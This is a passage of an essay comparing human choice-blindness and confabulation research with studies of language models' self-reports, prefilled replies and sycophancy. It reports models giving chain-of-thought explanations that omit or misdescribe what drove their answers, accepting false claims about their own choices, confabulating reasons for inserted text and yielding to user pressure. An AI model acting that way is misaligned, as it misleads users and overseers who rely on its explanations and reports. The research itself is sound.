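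Lee takes this as a reason to read such explanations as plausible text rather than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. The results support a narrower conclusion, that diagnosing an error well is no sign of good judgement. DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been correct, since the model attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 attempts, as someone relying on a stereotype would. But it produced the diagnosis after seeing the right answers, and an outsider with the same information could have made the same guess. The study also used only three texts, counted a word without checking what each model meant by it, and did not give people the same task.

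### Explanations that fail without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models misreport what moved their answers even when researchers aren't trying to trick them. They used ordinary questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both or no to both.

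One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Either argument might be acceptable on its own, but no consistent rule produces both. In 200 runs of each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

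Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a limited-length chain of thought, on 0.04% (two pairs).

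Claude 3.7 Sonnet does almost perfectly on Arcuschin and colleagues' measure, although it failed to mention three-quarters of the cues that Chen and colleagues planted. The two percentages differ partly because Chen and colleagues count only answers that a cue changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all question pairs, including the great majority in which the order of the names made little difference. Arcuschin and colleagues' low rates show that the order of the names rarely influences the better models, but they don't show whether those models would report the influence when it occurs.

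Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations may still be accurate. A change of wording may lead a model to recall different facts, and its explanation may then correctly report the facts that produced each answer. Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers in much the same way. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often kept their facts fixed for one version of a question and altered them for the other. They also found part of the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

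All of these studies infer the real influence from patterns in the answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers traced the computation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

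Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory of shared beliefs, since anyone who had been to school would have guessed the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude.

The researchers also used these methods to confirm that one of Claude's explanations was correct. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, they found the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64, among its internal computations. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. The tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, so finding a step is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

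### Is an incomplete explanation a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test does not distinguish an incomplete explanation from a wrong one. A model's computation has a vast number of interacting parts, so any explanation in words has to leave some out. If someone says she took a flat for its kitchen, her reason is not false just because the afternoon light also influenced her.

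They reasoned that if a model omits the cue through selection, then some of its other explanations for the same answer should include it. To test this they ran each question 128 times and kept the *n* runs in which the model switched to the cued answer. If *c* of those explanations mention the cue, the chance that a random *k* of them include at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

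where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 8 explanations mention the cue, faithful@1 is 25% and faithful@4 is already 79%.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. In the ordinary version of the test, at least 80% of changed answers didn't mention the cue. When the cue was the professor and the models had 16 attempts, faithful@*k* reached nearly 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models from Meta. When the cue was a data tag or a black square beside the answer, extra attempts made hardly any difference for any model. The selection theory therefore fits only the professor cue, and fits well only for gemma-3-4b-it.

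Even that result is shaky, because it relies on another language model to detect mentions, and this judge agreed with the researchers in only 80% of cases. Any false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly saw a mention in one explanation out of ten would have an 81% chance of reporting at least one false mention in 16 attempts. The flat results for tags and squares suggest that the judge did not make such errors with every cue, but it may have made them with the professor cue.

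Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight length limits cause much of the omission. But their measure gives a model more attempts, not more space for each explanation, and Chen and colleagues found that explanations that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it. Users also normally read only one explanation, so it helps them little that more attempts might have produced a better one.

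Their distinction is still sound, and it divides the cases in this section. A chain of thought that gives good chemical grounds for C and leaves out the professor may be incomplete. The account of carrying the 1 has a different problem, because it describes a procedure that the researchers did not find. The nurse explanations are also hard to defend. The model credited the younger candidate with problem-solving skills that the older one lacked, but it mostly stopped preferring that candidate once the genders changed, even though the skills stayed the same. Whether anyone should have to disclose every influence is a separate question of fairness.

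### Reporting decision weights

Models do considerably better on a task close to the one in which people chose between rental homes. Adam Morris, who led those studies, also worked on the model version. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's choices followed randomly drawn weights on five features of the options, and the training examples never stated those weights.

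The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and used these to estimate how much each feature affected the choices. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each feature, so a model could not look back at its choices to work out the answer. Nor could it guess from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

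| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models serve as the outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson asked for, and the trained models reported the weights clearly more accurately than they did. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice at reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The practice also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

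Plunkett and colleagues compare the practised models with the figure of about 0.80 for people choosing homes. People choosing films averaged 0.57, close to the models' figure before any practice. But the human and model figures come from separate studies, whose differences could affect the results. People weighed nine features and the models five. The human figure averages each person's own correlation, while the model figure pools all the characters. The people also had no training in reporting their weights.

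It is also unclear how the models produced accurate reports. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the reports' accuracy may have been a side effect of the training that produced the preferences, without anything like introspection. They also gave the models a list of features and asked for ratings, which the planted-cue studies did not do. Their results therefore show that a model can report some influences when asked, but not that it will report them without being asked.

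No published study appears to have given people and models the same planted-cue test, and figures from separate experiments are hard to compare. Fewer than a third of the people whom Maier helped by swinging a cord mentioned the hint, which is close to the 25% and 39% that Chen and colleagues found for models. But Maier's hint was a casual movement that people could easily have missed, while the models had most of their cues in writing. A fair comparison would give both the same questions, the same sentence about the professor and the same request for an explanation. Researchers would still know less about what had swayed each person than about what had swayed each model, because they would have to divide the people into a group that read the sentence and a group that did not.

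## Do people notice when a choice they did not make is presented as theirs?

In a choice blindness experiment, a participant picks one of two options. The experimenter secretly gives her the other and asks why she chose it. Most people say nothing about the swap, and many explain what they like about the option they rejected. The psychologists who devised the method concluded that people usually fail to notice. Experiments published in December 2025 suggest that many do notice but keep quiet, at least when the swap happens on a computer screen.

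The method avoids a problem with the stockings experiment, which could not show which shoppers had misreported their reasons. Here the experimenter knows what each person chose. If someone gives a reason that is true only of the option she rejected, that reason cannot be why she made her choice.

### A card trick with faces

At Lund University in Sweden, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs they also asked for reasons. For three of those six, the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs in the series, they made a swap:

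1. The experimenter held up two photographs. Behind each he had hidden a copy of the other.
2. The participant pointed to the face she preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid a hidden card towards her, covering the photograph she had chosen with his sleeve.
4. About two seconds later she picked up the card, which showed the face she had rejected, and explained why she had chosen it.

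The researchers recorded a concurrent detection if a participant gave any sign at the time of a swap that something was wrong. Afterwards, they asked all participants increasingly specific questions, starting with their opinion of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, and finally described the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something like it looked through their pictures and pointed out the ones they suspected, which the researchers counted as retrospective detections.

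Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. The remaining participants caught 46 of these (13%) at once and at most 26% in total. The 26% is a generous estimate because it includes swaps pointed out by people who also suspected genuine pictures. People caught somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with the less similar pairs of faces, they caught at most 27% at once.

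People also overestimated their ability to notice the swaps. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment like this one to everyone who had not voiced suspicion, and asked whether they would have noticed the swaps. Of those who had noticed none, 84% believed they would have.

### Reasons for a rejected face

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored each one from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. Explanations of swapped faces scored the same as explanations of faces people had chosen. They were also about as long and contained no more laughter. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

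Some explanations fit only the swapped face, so the reasons they give played no part in the choice. For example, a man who chose a blonde woman may say he picked her for her dark hair. Others fit only the original face, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman says he chose her because she smiled. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either picture. Johansson and colleagues put an explanation in one of the first two categories only when all the raters agreed.

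They also raised the more radical possibility that, if people explain real and swapped choices in the same way, they confabulate about their real choices too. In a second study, published in 2006, Johansson and colleagues collected 480 more explanations from 80 people to look for subtler differences between the two kinds of explanation. The participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute, then compared word frequencies and used software to compare the meanings of the explanations. They again found very few differences.

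That similarity is weak evidence that people confabulate about their real choices. In both cases a person looks at a photograph and describes what is attractive about it. The same sentence could correctly report one choice and misreport the other, and no one could tell which from its wording. Morris and colleagues' studies of rental homes, in which people's reports closely matched their choices, are better evidence about ordinary choices.

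### Moral views, votes and pensions

Researchers have since swapped things other than faces, and a 2026 study used the method on people who rate chatbots' replies. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate how strongly they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. When a participant turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter had participants read the reversed statement aloud, summed up their apparent view ("so you do agree that…") and asked them to explain it.

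Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Fifty-three percent argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking. Those who objected nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment, run shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. While each participant answered 12 questions that divided the left and right coalitions, the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. He altered an average of 6.8 answers per participant and asked participants to explain about four of them. When he added up the answers, 92% of participants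 accepted a total that put them in the opposing political camp.

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) ran a more complicated test in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They had 98 people build imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds, then twice replaced one fund, first with a similar one and later with one that carried a very different risk.

| What the researchers changed | People | Share of changes caught |
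|---|---|---|
| Faces, by card trick | 118 | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| General moral principles | 81 | 33.8% at once, 44.4% in all |
| Current moral issues | 79 | 48.6% at once, 50.0% in all |
| Answers on election issues | 113 | 22% of the altered answers discussed |
| Pension funds | 98 | 28.5% to 37.2% in all |

The pension result is a range because the experiment ended for the 24 people who caught the first replacement. The higher figure assumes that they would also have caught the second, more obvious one.

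The pension study also shows that people can miss a swap without inventing reasons. McLaughlin and Somerville analysed 115 explanations that people gave without noticing the replacement. Of these, 62% described the fund the person had really chosen, and only 20% fitted the replacement better. One participant praised a fund for holding safe government bonds, which was true of his original choice but not of the biotechnology fund on the screen. Most people who missed the change therefore still had their real reasons and had only overlooked an altered line on a screen.

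### Why some swaps are easier to catch

People seem more likely to notice a replacement when they take more care over the choice and know more about the subject. In the pension study, each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of catching a replacement by about 4 percentage points, and each extra correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge raised it by 8 points. Each additional fund in the portfolio lowered it by 6 points.

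In the moral survey, people were more likely to notice that an answer had been reversed the stronger their opinion on the question was, as measured by its distance from the middle of the scale. But they still missed 31.4% of reversals of the most extreme answers, where a 1 became a 9 or a 9 became a 1. People who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else.

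People can also miss a swap between options that seem easy to tell apart. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a supermarket tasting in which shoppers chose between two jams and then tasted their "choice" again from a jar with a hidden second compartment, which allowed the other jam to be swapped in. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed it less than half the time.

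People may miss the change because they forget what they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested this in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* by asking 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers changed three of the ratings by three points, then showed people the ratings again and asked for reasons. People objected to 40.5% of the altered ratings. After a short break, the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall the originals.

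People recalled the exact original for 46.2% of the altered ratings and 45.8% of the unaltered ones. They did worse on the alterations they had missed (42.7%) than on those they had caught (52.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They gave the false rating as their own only 2.7% of the time. Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have judged the face again instead of remembering their rating. Either way, most people who let a false rating pass had not adopted it, which raises the question of whether they had noticed that it was false.

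### People who noticed and said nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, call this possibility covert detection and designed two experiments to look for it. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought people had rated as more beautiful. After eight choices, the computer showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before participants explained their choice. An eye-tracker measured their pupils during those seconds, because pupils widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

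People reported 56.4% of the swaps when they happened. They identified 92.1% in total, including those they marked on the sheet. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had clearly let pass without comment. Only 10 of the 41 people spoke up at the first swap, but 31 marked it later.

Someone could find most of the swaps just by marking nearly every pair. To rule this out, Grassi and colleagues calculated d-prime, a standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart:

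d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of swapped pairs that a person marked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unswapped pairs they marked. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Someone who marks pairs at random marks the same share of both kinds, so their d-prime is 0 however many they mark.

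In this experiment the hit rate averaged 84.4% and the false-alarm rate 3.3%. Their *z* values are about 1.01 and −1.84, so d-prime is 2.85. Grassi and colleagues report 2.73 because they calculated d-prime for each person and then averaged the results. Under the usual assumptions, a person with a d-prime of 2.73 who saw one swapped pair and one unswapped pair could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

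A high d-prime shows that people could identify the swaps afterwards, but not that they noticed them when they happened. Suppose a woman noticed nothing at the time, but remembers explaining why she liked a picture of a bridge. If she then sees it on the sheet beside a picture she clearly prefers, she might work out that there was a swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have raised d-prime.

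Other evidence suggests many people noticed at the time. Before revealing anything, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures. Pupils also widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, and by a similar amount whether or not the person said anything. The researchers had too few usable recordings of swaps that people never identified (16, from 11 people) to tell whether pupils reacted to those too.

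Ten people did not mention a single swap while it was happening, but on average they marked 6.7 of the eight on the sheet. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who had reported only some swaps attributed the others to pressing the wrong key or to a fault in the experiment. Some participants had no strong preference between the pictures, or appeared to change their minds when they saw the other one.

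### The same test with faces

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the original study had. The 23 participants reported 59.8% of the swaps at once, slightly more than in the first experiment, but did much worse on the sheet, where they marked only 20 (29.4%) of the 68 swaps they had not reported at once. They identified 71.7% of the swaps in all, and d-prime fell to 1.23.

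The sheet probably underestimates how many of those 68 they had noticed. People marked only 52.7% of the swaps that they had reported aloud, so they must have forgotten many that they had certainly noticed. We can make a rough correction by assuming that people who noticed silently remembered equally well, and that people who noticed nothing marked swapped pairs as rarely as unswapped ones, which was 8.7% of the time. If *n* is the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, then

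0.527*n* + 0.087(1 − *n*) = 0.294

which gives *n* ≈ 0.47. On these assumptions, people had noticed about half of the swapped faces that they let pass.

Pupils widened even for swapped faces that people neither reported nor marked. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of conscious surprise, which people could have forgotten by the time they saw the sheet. The Lund researchers found a similar widening in an earlier study but attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Pupil size alone cannot show which explanation is right. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study of voters in Argentina, found that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they did not detect the swap, which also fits either explanation.

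### How much of the older evidence is silence?

Part of the original result probably arose because some people noticed a swap but didn't say so. In the 2005 study, only people who said they had noticed something went on to look through their pictures, so this check could not identify those who had noticed but kept quiet. Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version with faces in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). Participants reported only 16.9% of the swaps as they happened. Of the 32 participants, 12 reported at least one swap at the time, and another 12 described the swaps when a form later asked whether they had noticed any problems. Taya and colleagues caution that some of the later reports may have been guesses.

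People also seem to speak up more readily when they have less reason to trust the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which participants mentioned more mismatches when the experimenter seemed incompetent. They may have felt less awkward about complaining, or been less ready to assume that the mistake was their own.

But several findings are hard to explain if people only kept quiet about swaps they had noticed. When Johansson and colleagues asked their participants in 2005 whether anything had seemed odd, they learned of only one swap that people had not already reported. When Grassi and colleagues asked a similar question, most participants mentioned the changed pictures. The Lund participants were often surprised, and sometimes disbelieving, when they learned of the trick. Hall and colleagues argue that people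 who have just defended the opposite of their own moral view have an incentive to claim they noticed, so the final interview should produce too many reports of detection. And in Singapore, 7 of the 12 people who had already reported a swap did not report a later one, although they had shown they were willing to complain.

People in the 2005 study let 308 swaps pass at the time. If they had silently noticed 29.4% of these, as the results for faces suggest, they would have noticed 39% of all the swaps. At the corrected rate of 47%, they would have noticed 54%, so roughly half would still have escaped them in either case. This is only an illustration, since Grassi and colleagues warn that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A computer can malfunction, but a person who has just watched someone slide a card across the table to her has good reason to think it is the one she chose.

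The Lund group does not appear to have published a reply to Grassi and colleagues. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Gabriel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) is their closest answer, although it came earlier. The researchers told participants to look out for false outcomes, which removed most of the reason to keep quiet about them, but participants still accepted some options they had not chosen. The researchers suggest that people weigh their sense of a mismatch against their belief that what they see is reliable, and miss the swap when that belief is stronger. In 2005 the group had expected most people to spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

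Covert detection also changes how to interpret the explanations. Of Grassi and colleagues' ten silent participants, eight said they had given reasons for the swapped picture. Another participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway. These people knew they had not made the choice, so they were going along with what they took to be the task rather than confabulating. When a reason fits only the swapped face, we can therefore conclude that it did not produce the choice, but not that the speaker believed it. Some of the older explanations that researchers counted as confabulation may have been cooperation of this kind, and we could not tell which ones from the words alone.

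### Whether people come to prefer what they were given

People who were only playing along should return to their original preference when they choose again. Johansson and colleagues tested this by showing participants the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants picked the face they had originally chosen in 93% of the unswapped pairs but only 56% of the swapped ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the swaps nearly erased the original preferences but did not reverse them overall.

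This suggests that many people really accepted the swapped face, but it does not show that they failed to notice the swap. Grassi and colleagues think that people with weak preferences may notice the other picture, decide they like it just as well, and change their minds.

In the Swedish election study, people marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line before and after discussing their answers. Those with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side that the false total favoured, compared with 1.7 in a control group with unaltered answers. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

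Attempts in other countries to change political views have had mixed results. The Argentine study found no change in voting intentions. In the United States, according to *Depolarizing American voters*, false answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". Grassi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Strandberg and others reported lasting changes in political attitudes.

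The effect seems to fade for faces. Taya and colleagues had people rate each face separately after the experiment and again about two weeks later. They measured how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

| Type of choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained, no swap | 0.91 | 0.58 |
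| Not explained | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the day of the experiment, people still preferred their original choices after a swap, but by less than half as much as when they had explained a choice that wasn't swapped. Two weeks later, the 25 people who re-rated the faces preferred their original choices by about the same amount whether or not there had been a swap.

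## Do language models notice when a choice is misattributed to them?

Most language models correct a user who calmly attributes the wrong choice to them, because their real choice is still in the conversation. They are much worse at noticing the error when researchers alter the conversation to show a choice the model did not make. People in choice blindness experiments usually have only their memory to rely on, so neither result is directly comparable with the human results.

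### Raters who explained the wrong reply

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on both people and models. The human raters whose rankings help to train chatbots often read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Wu recruited 50 people online to do this for 20 pairs of replies each. After ten of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two replies and asked the person why they had picked it. Six of these pages showed the reply the person had picked, and four showed the rejected reply under a heading that said the person had selected it.

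People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater had chosen a reply explaining how people came to link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

Most raters did not go that far. Wu sorted the 200 explanations by which reply they described:

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
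|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that would fit either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the swaps therefore led people to give reasons taken from the reply they had rejected. Wu treats the 69 explanations that described the original as a sign of implicit detection. But these people may only have remembered their reasons and not read the page closely, as many of the people who built pension portfolios seem to have done. Language models sorted the explanations, though Wu reports a manual check of the results.

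Wu found that 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine of them described the manipulation in the questionnaire though they had objected to none of their four swaps. Some of the 91% therefore probably reflects swaps that raters noticed but didn't report, as Wu acknowledges. This matters for judging how well people know their own choices, but not for a company collecting ratings, because a rater who notices and says nothing leaves the same wrong record as one who doesn't notice.

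### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu tested the models on 200 pairs of replies from the same collection. Each model picked one reply as the better one and gave its reasons. The user then said something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had preferred B, and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the user used the same wording but named the reply the model had picked.

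Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When a model accepted it, the result could closely resemble human choice blindness. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the user told it that it had preferred that reply, it praised the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

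Wu then repeated the test with models that had stated their choice without giving reasons. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six still rejected almost every false statement.

Wu concludes that some models had been matching the user's claim against their earlier text instead of monitoring their own choices. That doesn't fully explain the result, because DeepSeek-R1 still had its bare choice in the context, and "B" is easier to check against "Response A" than a paragraph of argument is. Perhaps a model is less likely to go along with the user when doing so would contradict an argument it has written, rather than just a single letter.

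Wu tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three Llama models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, so the acceptance rates may be out of date.

### Giving way to pressure

The raters and the models faced different tasks. Raters saw one reply and had no record of which one they had picked. The models had both replies and their own choice in the context, usually with their reasons. To put raters in the same position, Wu would have had to leave their completed answer sheets in front of them while telling them they had picked the other reply. Most people would presumably check the sheet and object.

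Another difference is that the raters got the false information from a web page, while the models got it from a user who asked for an explanation. A model that answers "A is stronger because…" may be doing what the user seems to want, much as some people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment explained a picture they knew they had not chosen. This tendency to give up an answer to agree with the user is called sycophancy, and it makes a model's failure to object hard to interpret.

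Wu measured sycophancy in a separate condition, where the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, then said the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave way in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution for the other two.

The user had told these models the truth about their choice, so there was no misattribution to notice. Giving way was not clearly a mistake either, because which of two replies is better is partly a matter of taste. The researchers who built the collection agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time. Wu did not put the same pressure on the human raters, so we do not know how many of them would also have changed their minds.

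### Changing what the conversation shows

Replacing the model's earlier reply and leaving no trace of the original matches the card trick more closely. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless preferences, such as whether the model liked independent or blockbuster games better. They first asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 of 1,527 questions.

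The researchers then started a new conversation in which the model appeared to have given the opposite answer, with reasons. The user asked for a final choice. After the model replied, the user explained that someone might have inserted text into its earlier replies and asked whether it had written them all itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 9% of the inserted replies and never disowned a genuine one. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as

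balanced accuracy = (share of inserted replies identified + share of genuine replies accepted) / 2

which here is about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 69% and 72% when they let the model reason before answering or described in detail how such insertions work. If it still never disowned a genuine reply, it was then catching roughly 40% of the false ones. Several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, identified almost none under the ordinary question.

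In another 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference without reporting a problem. This looks like covert detection, but the model may only have considered the question afresh and returned to its usual preference. In one conversation, the inserted reply expressed a preference for an open-plan office. The model then chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially". It had never given that answer, so the explanation was confabulated.

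When the model identified an insertion and explained how it could tell, it most often mentioned a style unlike its own or a contradiction between two replies. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more likely to disown inserted text after another model had rephrased it. Any careful reader could use these clues, so a model can pass this test without remembering having made the choice.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open-weight models by replacing "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", each time a model wrote it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. When they tried to explain the odd word, they usually blamed themselves or the user. One said it had been trying to be playful, and another apologised for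 making a mistake. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, the people also tended to assume that they had made the mistake themselves.

Every model's next words became less predictable after a substitution, which Cetoli interprets as the model registering the change internally even when it doesn't mention it. But a strange word makes the next word harder to predict regardless of who wrote it, so the result doesn't establish a parallel with widening pupils. The test also made accurate reporting unusually difficult, because the program replaced "the" even in the models' comments about the problem. The models had at most about 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the largest models available.

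### Answers labelled as the model's own

Claude Opus 4.5 kept the inserted preference in about two-thirds of Wang and colleagues' conversations. One reason may be that models give extra weight to any answer that appears to be theirs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. The model, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two answers. It then received advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and made a final choice. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

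The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the visible answer was attributed to a different model. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it was their own.

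Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a task so easy that it never made mistakes, deciding which of two numbers was even, and sometimes showed it the wrong answer as its own. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had really given, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, across all types of advice, although it would not have given any of them itself.

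In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues found a related bias when models had to recall the features of options they had chosen between. Most models were more likely to match a good feature to the correct option if they had picked that option. The bias was generally weaker in larger models. The researchers also gave a separate task to both models and 284 people, and some models showed less bias than the people did.

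Kumaran and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation of sycophancy. Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees. With two possible answers, an ideal reasoner's confidence would become

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

With *c* at 80% and *a* at 70%, confidence should fall to about 63%, and the reasoner should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, a drop of that size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

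The adviser was another model, so there was no user to please, and the model being tested gave supportive advice close to the weight it deserved. Kumaran and colleagues therefore think simple sycophancy does not explain the pattern, although training models to satisfy users may have contributed to it. The models that gave way under pressure in Wu's study may similarly have been overreacting to disagreement in general.

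### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

A model can also check a reply in ways other than rereading it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

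They could have worked this out from the text, because bread had nothing to do with the sentence. To find out whether they also used something else, Lindsey altered their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, by adding the pattern associated with bread while they read the sentence. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

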